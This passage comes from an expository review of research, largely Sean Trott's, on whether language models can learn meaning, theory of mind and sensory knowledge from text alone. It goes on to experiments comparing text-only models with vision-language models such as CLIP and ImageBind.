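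The difference in accuracy between people and GPT-3 is less secure than the regression result. The researchers recruited 1,156 people online but kept only 613, mainly because the others got a question wrong about where the object really was. Among everyone who named one of the two places, including people who were later excluded, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The higher figure from the 613 is probably the better estimate, because the researchers had set the exclusion rules in advance. Most of the wrong answers about where the object really was also named neither place, which suggests that those people weren't paying attention.

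The version of GPT-3 in this study had extra training to follow instructions. Trott and colleagues left out models trained on human feedback, because such feedback arguably isn't part of the statistics of language. But the original GPT-3, which is a fairer measure of what predicting text can achieve, got only 60.4%. GPT-3 had also processed over 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a child could learn this from language alone.

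The paper describes three ways to interpret the results. A supporter of the duck test would say that GPT-3 has a weaker form of the human ability, while a supporter of axiomatic rejection would say that the task must be flawed. The third view, differential construct validity, is that one test may measure different things in people and in models. The psychologist Tomer Ullman takes roughly this view, arguing that people judge intelligence partly by the process behind the behaviour. Trott and colleagues don't endorse any of the three.

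### Later models and harder tests

Later models did better on the standard task. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-4 answered 95% of a new set of false belief questions correctly. But OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on human feedback, so its success is weaker evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

Ullman then showed that small changes to the stories could make a model fail. In one of the standard stories, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many standard stories but failed when a change like this removed the false belief. Jones and colleagues point out that Ullman didn't give the altered stories to people, so it isn't certain that people would pass. Natalie Shapira and colleagues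 later tested 15 models on six tasks and found that none was robust to such changes.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the passages about Sean and the other characters to 41 open-weight models. Only 14 were reliably sensitive to what the character knew. The best models, 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3. Larger models generally did better, but all 41 failed the regression test. The researchers left out the leading commercial models because their developers don't disclose how they train them. Those models might well do better.

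The same study found an effect that text could explain. People are more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". This may be because people tend to say "thinks" when a belief is doubtful. Many of the models show the same bias, and the size of the human effect falls almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. So text statistics are in principle enough to produce a bias as strong as people's, but none of the 41 models matched people's sensitivity to what John knows.

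Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, examined OLMo 2 at different points in its training. The 13-billion-parameter model generally learned to identify where things were before it learned to identify where someone falsely believed them to be, as one would expect if the second ability builds on the first. But the finished model also made some strange mistakes. In one story, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. Marta knows where the wine is, yet when stories like this ended with a phrase such as "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model tended to favour the original place. It could identify who had moved the object but not who first put it away.

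Someone who solved the task by tracking who did what and who saw it shouldn't make these mistakes, so these mistakes are some of the better evidence for differential construct validity, at least for this model and these stories. However, Rivière and colleagues didn't give the new questions to people, who share some of the bias that the word "thinks" produces.

### What text contains about the senses

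Other studies look more directly for sensory knowledge. For *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms*, Trott and Bergen (2022) collected the same kind of sensory and motor ratings that Vinaya and colleagues used, for 112 ambiguous words, each presented in four sentences. Earlier surveys had asked about words in isolation, which is a problem for a word like "market", because people can see and smell a fish market but not a housing market. Adding the ratings to BERT improved predictions of how closely related people judged two uses of a word to be. So BERT's vectors lacked some information that the ratings captured, although a stronger model might lack less.

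In 2025 Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of words with people's. According to the summary in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025), text-only models agreed best with people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, and less well on sensory and motor features. A defender of grounding would predict this pattern. But Wang and colleagues also found that a model may contain more sensory information than it normally uses. When they told a text-only model to imagine seeing what a caption described and let it write a continuation, its internal vectors became more like those of a model trained only on images. Telling it to imagine hearing the scene made its vectors more like those of a model trained on sounds.

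He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, studied this kind of similarity in more detail. They gave 1,000 photographs to vision models trained only on images, and the photographs' captions to language models trained only on text. They then fitted a regression to predict one model's vector for each item from the other model's vector, and tested it on items they had held back. The predictions were best in the middle and later layers of the networks. Turning the photographs grey or tilting them made little difference, but removing either the objects or the background made the predictions worse. Scrambling the words of the captions also worsened predictions of language vectors from vision vectors. When people chose between two computer-generated pictures for the same description, the one they preferred usually fitted the description's vector better.

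These results bear on Bender and Koller's thought experiment about unlinked text and photographs. The two kinds of data apparently lead to partly similar structures, but He and colleagues could find the similarity only because they knew which caption belonged to which photograph. The regression supplied the link that Bender and Koller said was missing. A text-only model might therefore represent coconuts as similar to mangoes, much as a vision model does, and still be unable to pick out a coconut. It may need little extra training to do so, however. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a single linear map between a vision model and a language model was enough for the pair to caption images.

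### Tests made of words

In his essay on the ineffable, Trott raises a problem for this whole line of research. A text-only model takes in and produces only text, so any test for it has to be written in language. Researchers can therefore test only knowledge that they can at least partly express in language. A model might learn from text to give the right answers about such knowledge, perhaps by a different route from people. Trott compares this to learning a map without knowing the territory. Written tests may thus be unable to find the limits of what text can teach.

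The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table. Like the person in Searle's Chinese Room, it would give all the right answers without using the method the test was meant to detect.

Some experiences are hard to put into words. Trott has never read a description of a face that really fits, unless it said that the person looks exactly like someone the reader already knows. English speakers agree less about what to call a smell than about what to call something they see. But the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, name smells as consistently as sights, so the difficulty seems to lie partly in English. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argued that pain resists language and even destroys it. In the McGill Pain Questionnaire, which Ronald Melzack helped develop, patients describe their pain by choosing from groups of words. "Throbbing"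 and "beating", for example, both suggest pain with a rhythm. A model could learn from text which of these words go with which illness, but matching them well would show only that it had learned how people talk about pain.

Training on text alone is most likely to fall short in the areas that are hardest to test in writing. Researchers could show a model pictures to test whether it recognises faces, but it would then no longer be a text-only model.

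The argument is weaker for things that people can easily express. People may be able to write down the right answer without having written enough for a model to work it out. For example, anyone could say that a warm thermos can press the wrinkles out of a skirt, but hardly anyone ever has. When a model fails on an item like this, researchers learn something about the text that actually exists. Trott's argument shows that success on a written test can't prove a model used the same method as people, and that failure doesn't rule out some text-trained model eventually succeeding. Both points are compatible with Trott's view that the debate should depend mainly on experiments.

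Trott recommends adversarial testing, which means changing test items so that a shortcut stops working. The transparent bag and the questions about Marta, for example, each ruled out a simple explanation of a model's success. Altered items are still made of words, so a model could in principle learn those answers too, but adversarial testing can make shortcuts less plausible because a lookup table would need an entry for every variation. Trott and colleagues borrow a similar idea from research on animals. If an ape responds the same way to closed eyes, a turned head and a barrier, the best explanation may be that it understands what "not seeing" is.

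Inspecting a model's internal workings could distinguish a lookup table from a model that keeps track of what each character has seen, even if all their answers agreed. But to judge whether a model solves the task the way people do, researchers would also need to know how people solve it, which is disputed, and how similar the two processes must be. Accepting any process that gives the right answers would amount to the duck test, while requiring every detail of the human brain would rule out models in advance. Inspection also can't settle whether a representation is grounded, as the experiment with photographs and captions shows.

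All this complicates Trott's earlier sympathy for the duck test. The essay extends Trott's 2022 concession about grounding to a more general one, that a system could behave exactly as if it understood and still be using a different solution. This doesn't commit Trott to axiomatic rejection, since it leaves open which solution a given model uses. But a proponent of the duck test who accepts it can no longer rely on behavior alone, and has to look at how the system produces that behavior.

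## Experiments on models trained on text and images

Vision-language models are trained on both text and images, and researchers can test them with pictures as well as words. Bender and Koller exempt these models from their argument, so the models' abilities don't directly show what can be learned from text alone. Trott uses them mainly to study how language and vision might work together.

### How a model learns to match captions with pictures

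CLIP, a widely used model from 2021, consists of two neural networks. One turns a caption into a vector, and the other cuts a picture into patches and turns the whole picture into a vector of the same length. The training data is a large collection of pictures with captions, which the networks process in batches. For picture i, the training procedure computes the probability of choosing the right caption from the batch:

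p(caption i | picture i) = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for picture i and caption j, and τ controls how much differences in similarity matter. Training adjusts both networks to raise this probability and the probability of choosing the right picture for each caption. Eventually a photograph of a coconut and the phrase "a coconut" have similar vectors. Unlike the octopus, such a model can therefore pick out the coconut from a row of objects, at least in photographs.

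In another common design, developers connect an already trained language model to a vision network and train the combination to answer questions about pictures.

Text-only models show what the statistics of language can produce. Trott uses vision-language models in a similar way, to test theories about how people combine language with vision. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) explain that theories of embodied simulation are usually stated in words and are hard to make precise enough to predict different results, whereas a working model has to be precise. If a model that has only learned which pictures go with which captions behaves like people in an experiment, then that kind of learning is enough to produce the behaviour.

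### The eagle in the nest

Jones and colleagues adapted five experiments that researchers had used to look for simulation in people, including versions of the sentence-picture task. One item has two sentences, in which a ranger sees an eagle either in the nest or in the sky. Neither sentence mentions wings, but the item's two pictures show an eagle with its wings folded and an eagle with its wings spread.

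A model of this type can't press a button, so the researchers measured the cosine similarity between each sentence and each picture, which gives four scores. The nest sentence matches the folded wings and the sky sentence matches the spread wings; the other two pairs are mismatches. If the matching pairs score higher on average, the model has connected the sentence with a shape that the sentence never mentions. Scoring one picture higher regardless of the sentence wouldn't produce this difference, because each picture appears in one matching pair and one mismatching pair.

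Sixty items tested shape, 24 tested orientation and 12 tested colour, such as coffee with or without milk. Others tested apparent size (a beer bottle in your fridge or at the far end of a counter) and volume (a baby crying beside you or down the hall).

The main model was ImageBind, which places text, images, sound and three other kinds of data in one vector space. Its vision network has 630 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and its text network has 302 million. The researchers also tested three versions of CLIP. The two smaller ones, with 120 million and 430 million parameters, were trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and the largest, with a billion parameters, was trained on about 2 billion. For a second test of volume, the researchers used CLAP, a model trained on 128,010 sounds with descriptions.

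Across all items, ImageBind gave matching pairs higher scores (p = 0.002). When each property was tested separately, the effect appeared only for shape (p < 0.001) and colour (p = 0.037). All three versions of CLIP showed the effect for shape, but only the largest showed it for colour. The two colour results are hardly independent, because ImageBind uses the largest CLIP's vision and text networks unchanged, so the evidence for colour rests on one pair of networks and 12 items. No model showed an effect for orientation, size or volume.

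Many of the differences were only about 0.01, on a scale where vectors pointing the same way score 1. Jones and colleagues reply that the effects found in people are small too, and that theories of simulation depend on whether the effects are systematic.

To find out where the models failed, the researchers wrote sentences that stated each feature outright, such as "The nail was horizontal." They compared these with the original sentences and, separately, with the pictures and sounds. The table shows where ImageBind gave matching pairs reliably higher scores.

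| Feature | Original sentence and picture or sound | Original sentence and outright statement | Outright statement and picture or sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour | Yes | No | Yes |
| Orientation | No | No | Yes |
| Size | No | No | No |
| Volume | No | No | No |

ImageBind could recognise an object's orientation when the sentence stated it, but had difficulty inferring it. It could match "The nail was horizontal" to the right picture, but it didn't connect hammering a nail into a wall with the nail being horizontal. It failed with size and volume even when the sentence stated them. Jones and colleagues suggest that size and volume matter little for matching pictures to captions and depend on where the observer is. The odd result for colour may just reflect the small number of items.

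They also gave both kinds of sentence to GPT-2 large, a text-only model with 762 million parameters. It showed no effect for any feature, and neither did BERT in a follow-up. They take this as support for the idea that training on images helps a model pick up implied features. But the difference between ImageBind and GPT-2 wasn't significant (p = 0.203), so the evidence for a benefit from images is weak. A later text-only model might also do better than GPT-2.

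### How well the models predict people's responses

Jones and colleagues then reanalysed nearly 17,000 responses from earlier experiments on people, covering every feature except colour. People were about 47 milliseconds slower when the picture or sound didn't match. The researchers used the regression test to check whether a model's similarity scores could account for this delay. GPT-2's scores made no difference (χ² for the effect of matching stayed at about 64). ImageBind's scores reduced χ² to 38, but matching still had a strong effect, even for shape. ImageBind therefore predicted some of people's behaviour, but was much less sensitive to matching than they were.

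ImageBind's failure on orientation is harder to interpret because the later study of 18 languages casts doubt on whether people show the orientation effect either. If they don't, ImageBind's orientation result may not differ much from theirs. But people can easily say which way the nail points when asked, and the follow-up suggests that ImageBind's text network doesn't represent the nail's orientation.

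The gap between models and people may arise partly because CLIP and ImageBind process words and pictures separately until the last step. The researchers therefore compared the smallest CLIP with ViLT, which processes both in a single network, and BridgeTower, which has two networks that exchange information. ViLT best predicted people's response times for shape, although it was trained on only about 4 million captioned pictures. This gives some support to theories that language and perception are closely combined in people. But BridgeTower also combines words and pictures and did worse than CLIP, so closer integration can't be the whole explanation.

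The results also leave open what the eagle effect means. It could show that people don't need simulation to respond as they do, since a model can produce a similar effect by learning which pictures go with which words. Or the model could be doing a simple form of simulation. Jones and Trott's short conference paper from earlier in 2024 had a more confident title, *Multimodal Language Models Show Evidence of Embodied Simulation*. The longer article rephrases that title as a question and describes its evidence as mixed.

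### Does language sharpen a sense of quantity?

Trott has also asked the reverse question, whether language changes how a model represents what is in a picture. *Does Language Stabilize Quantity Representations in Vision Transformers?* (Rivière, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which Trott co-wrote, tested an old idea that number words help people form exact concepts of number. If captions do something similar for models, a vision-language model should separate pictures of different quantities more clearly than one trained on images alone.

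Each picture showed 1 to 32 white dots or rectangles on a black background. For each number, the researchers took ten pairs of pictures with the same number of objects and ten pairs with different numbers. They compared the pictures' vectors in four vision-only models and in the vision networks of five CLIP models. Both types of model gave higher similarity scores to pairs with the same number than to pairs with different numbers, and the difference was slightly larger for the CLIP models (by 0.006, p = 0.03). The researchers accounted for the models' size, how finely the models divided images into patches, and the total area of white in the pictures.

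But the study couldn't control for training data. The CLIP models had trained on about 2 billion captioned pictures, and the vision-only models on about 14 million. Rivière and colleagues reply that if more data explained the result, the CLIP models should also have been more sensitive to the area of white, and they weren't. This makes data alone a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since more pictures could help with number and not with area. The vision-only models had also learned to sort pictures into 21,843 labelled categories, so the study compares two kinds of labelling more than it compares language with no language. Trott, in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)* (2025), calls the work preliminary and the effect "pretty small", and says the group may train its own models to get a better comparison.

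### Trott's case for more than one source

Trott expects images to help mainly because a second source of information might make a model's knowledge more robust, as with people. Trott argues that sight, sound and text carry overlapping information, so a model could sometimes use one to fill gaps in another. Language models and image recognition models often fail when their input changes slightly, and Trott thinks filling gaps this way might help.

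Trott accepts that a text-only model could probably learn much of what grounding provides. In 2022, for example, a team at Google connected a language model to a physics simulator, and the model got better at answering questions about how objects move. Trott suspects that enough extra training on text could have produced the same scores, but that the model's knowledge might have been less general.

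Vision-language models are a limited test of this idea. They lack touch, taste and smell, and with a few exceptions, such as Google's PaLM-E, they learn passively from pictures that someone else took. Trott thinks people learn much of what they know about the world by acting in it. A child can push a vase to see whether it falls, but CLIP has no control over which picture it gets next.

The argument also assumes that a model can identify which source to rely on. Trott describes a 2025 study in which researchers gave models a picture with a caption that contradicted it, such as a cat labelled as a dog. Many models tended to report what one source showed even when the question was about the other. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, found a related problem when models rated how concrete words are on a five-point scale. Pairing each word with a photograph reduced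 the typical error of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, from 1.14 to 0.82 on concrete words, but raised it from 0.77 to 1.07 on abstract ones. Pictures didn't mislead people as much in a similar test of how easily words bring images to mind. A second source can therefore make a model less reliable if the model fails to ignore it when it should.

### Older tests of space and number

Vision-language models have often struggled with spatial relations. What'sUp, a 2023 test, had models choose among four captions for a picture of, for example, a mug under a table. The captions differed only in the preposition. The best of the small open models scored 47.8%, compared with 25% for guessing and 100% for people. The models did not struggle in this way with a version about colours.

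The training data and method help explain this. Only about 0.2% of the captions in the training data contained prepositions of this kind. A batch rarely contains two captions that differ only in "on" and "under", so a model can usually find the right caption by recognising the objects. A model may therefore learn from web captions what a mug looks like but not what "under" means, even though the pictures contain that information.

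Counting was another weakness. In a study Trott discusses, researchers altered pictures of familiar things, such as by changing the number of rows on a chessboard. Five leading models of the time averaged only about 17% accuracy, usually giving the normal number instead. Knowledge that probably came from text overrode what was in the picture, the opposite of what one would hope for from the robustness argument. Molmo, a model trained to point at objects as it counts them, did relatively well. Trott finds this promising because people also count by pointing.

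These scores are now mostly of historical interest. Trott warned in 2025 against applying results from small open models to the leading ones, which have changed a great deal since. The reason for such failures is of more lasting interest. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used pictures of Go boards and found that the vision networks still represented quantity clearly for numbers beyond the range in which the full models could count reliably. The errors must therefore have arisen at a later stage, which fits the finding of Rivière and colleagues that even vision-only networks are sensitive to quantity.

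### The same model with and without images

If training on images improves what a model knows about the world, the model should also do better on questions without pictures. Several groups have tested this by comparing a text-only model with a version trained further on images.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, wrote 1,400 questions about the senses, such as which fruit has the roughest skin. In four pairs of models, the image-trained version scored an average of only 2.3 points higher than the text-only version. The best of the models tested, most of them from 2024, scored 69%, compared with 86% for people. Models did worst on questions about vision, especially those that required imagining how a shape would look after being turned or folded. Some image-trained models did worse than their text-only counterparts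 on a separate test of whether the vectors for sensation words were closer to those of their synonyms than to those of their opposites.

Other results are also mixed. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, text-only Qwen2.5 rated the concreteness of words more accurately than its image-trained version did when given no picture. *Vision and Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge* (2025) found that image-trained models often did better on text questions about how concepts fall into categories, but concluded that the training mainly helped them use knowledge they already had. Trott reports a similar disagreement in brain-imaging research. One study found that image-trained models better predicted activity in some brain areas while people read sentences, but a later study by the same group, using single words, found that text-only models did better on average.

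*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) reports the largest gains. It compared Llama models with and without vision on seven sets of text questions. The smaller vision model scored 77.5%, against 68.0% for the text-only version, and the larger one scored 85.5%, against 78.8%. The advantage was greatest for questions with concrete words, as a defender of grounding would expect. However, Meta (2024), which built the models, stated that it deliberately left the language model's parameters unchanged while training the added vision components on pictures. If those parameters also stayed the same in later training, it's hard to see how images could have improved answers to questions without pictures. Some other difference in training or prompting may be responsible.

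Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, show why image training might fail to help even on tasks where it should. They gave models short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums, with the lines in scrambled order, and asked how many of each shape the program would draw. The image-trained models did much better when they received the finished picture. But when they received only the program, they did no better than the text-only models they came from, and their internal vectors contained no more information about the shapes.

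The researchers then trained a model to produce, from the program alone, the internal vectors it would have produced from the program and picture together. It became better at counting shapes from the program, although this training included no counting questions. So images can improve how a model handles text, but the usual training apparently does little to cause this. This matters for Trott's robustness argument because two sources can't make up for each other if the model keeps them separate.

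### What a fair test of the octopus argument would need

None of these comparisons is a strong test of Bender and Koller's claim that text alone can't teach meaning. When an image-trained model does better, the reason may be its size, the extra text in its training captions, or its training in answering questions. When it does no better, text may already have supplied the knowledge, or the training may have failed to connect the pictures with the words. Bender and Koller also never claimed that adding pictures would be enough for understanding.

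*Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) comes closest to a matched comparison. Bylinina trained small language models on about 10 million words, roughly as much language as a child experiences. A word's vector normally starts as random numbers. In some of the models, Bylinina instead took the starting vectors for words that label parts of photographs from a vision network that had never trained on text. The models were otherwise the same, and all of them then learned only from text.

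The models with visual starting points scored an average of 1.3 points higher on a test of what objects are like, and the gain appeared in all nine versions. They gained two to three points on a second test, with questions such as whether a cucumber or a dune is more likely to be green. Their grammar didn't improve. Bylinina couldn't show that the words with visual starting points were responsible for the gains, because they were also the more common words. But the models had the same design and were trained on the same text, so this is better evidence than most that images can add something to a text-trained model.

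For a full test, researchers would train two models of the same size on the same text, including the captions. One would get each picture with its own caption, while the other would get the same pictures with the captions mixed up. Any difference between the models would come from the link between words and pictures, not from the amount of data. Researchers would need to repeat the training several times and ask the models text-only questions about both visible and invisible things.

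They would also need to do this with increasing amounts of text. A model trained on 10 million words might learn from pictures that cucumbers are green, while one trained on trillions could learn it from text. If the advantage disappeared as the amount of text grew, pictures would only be a faster way to learn the same things. An advantage that persisted however much text the models had would be much better evidence for Bender and Koller, who hold that more text can't make up for what is missing.
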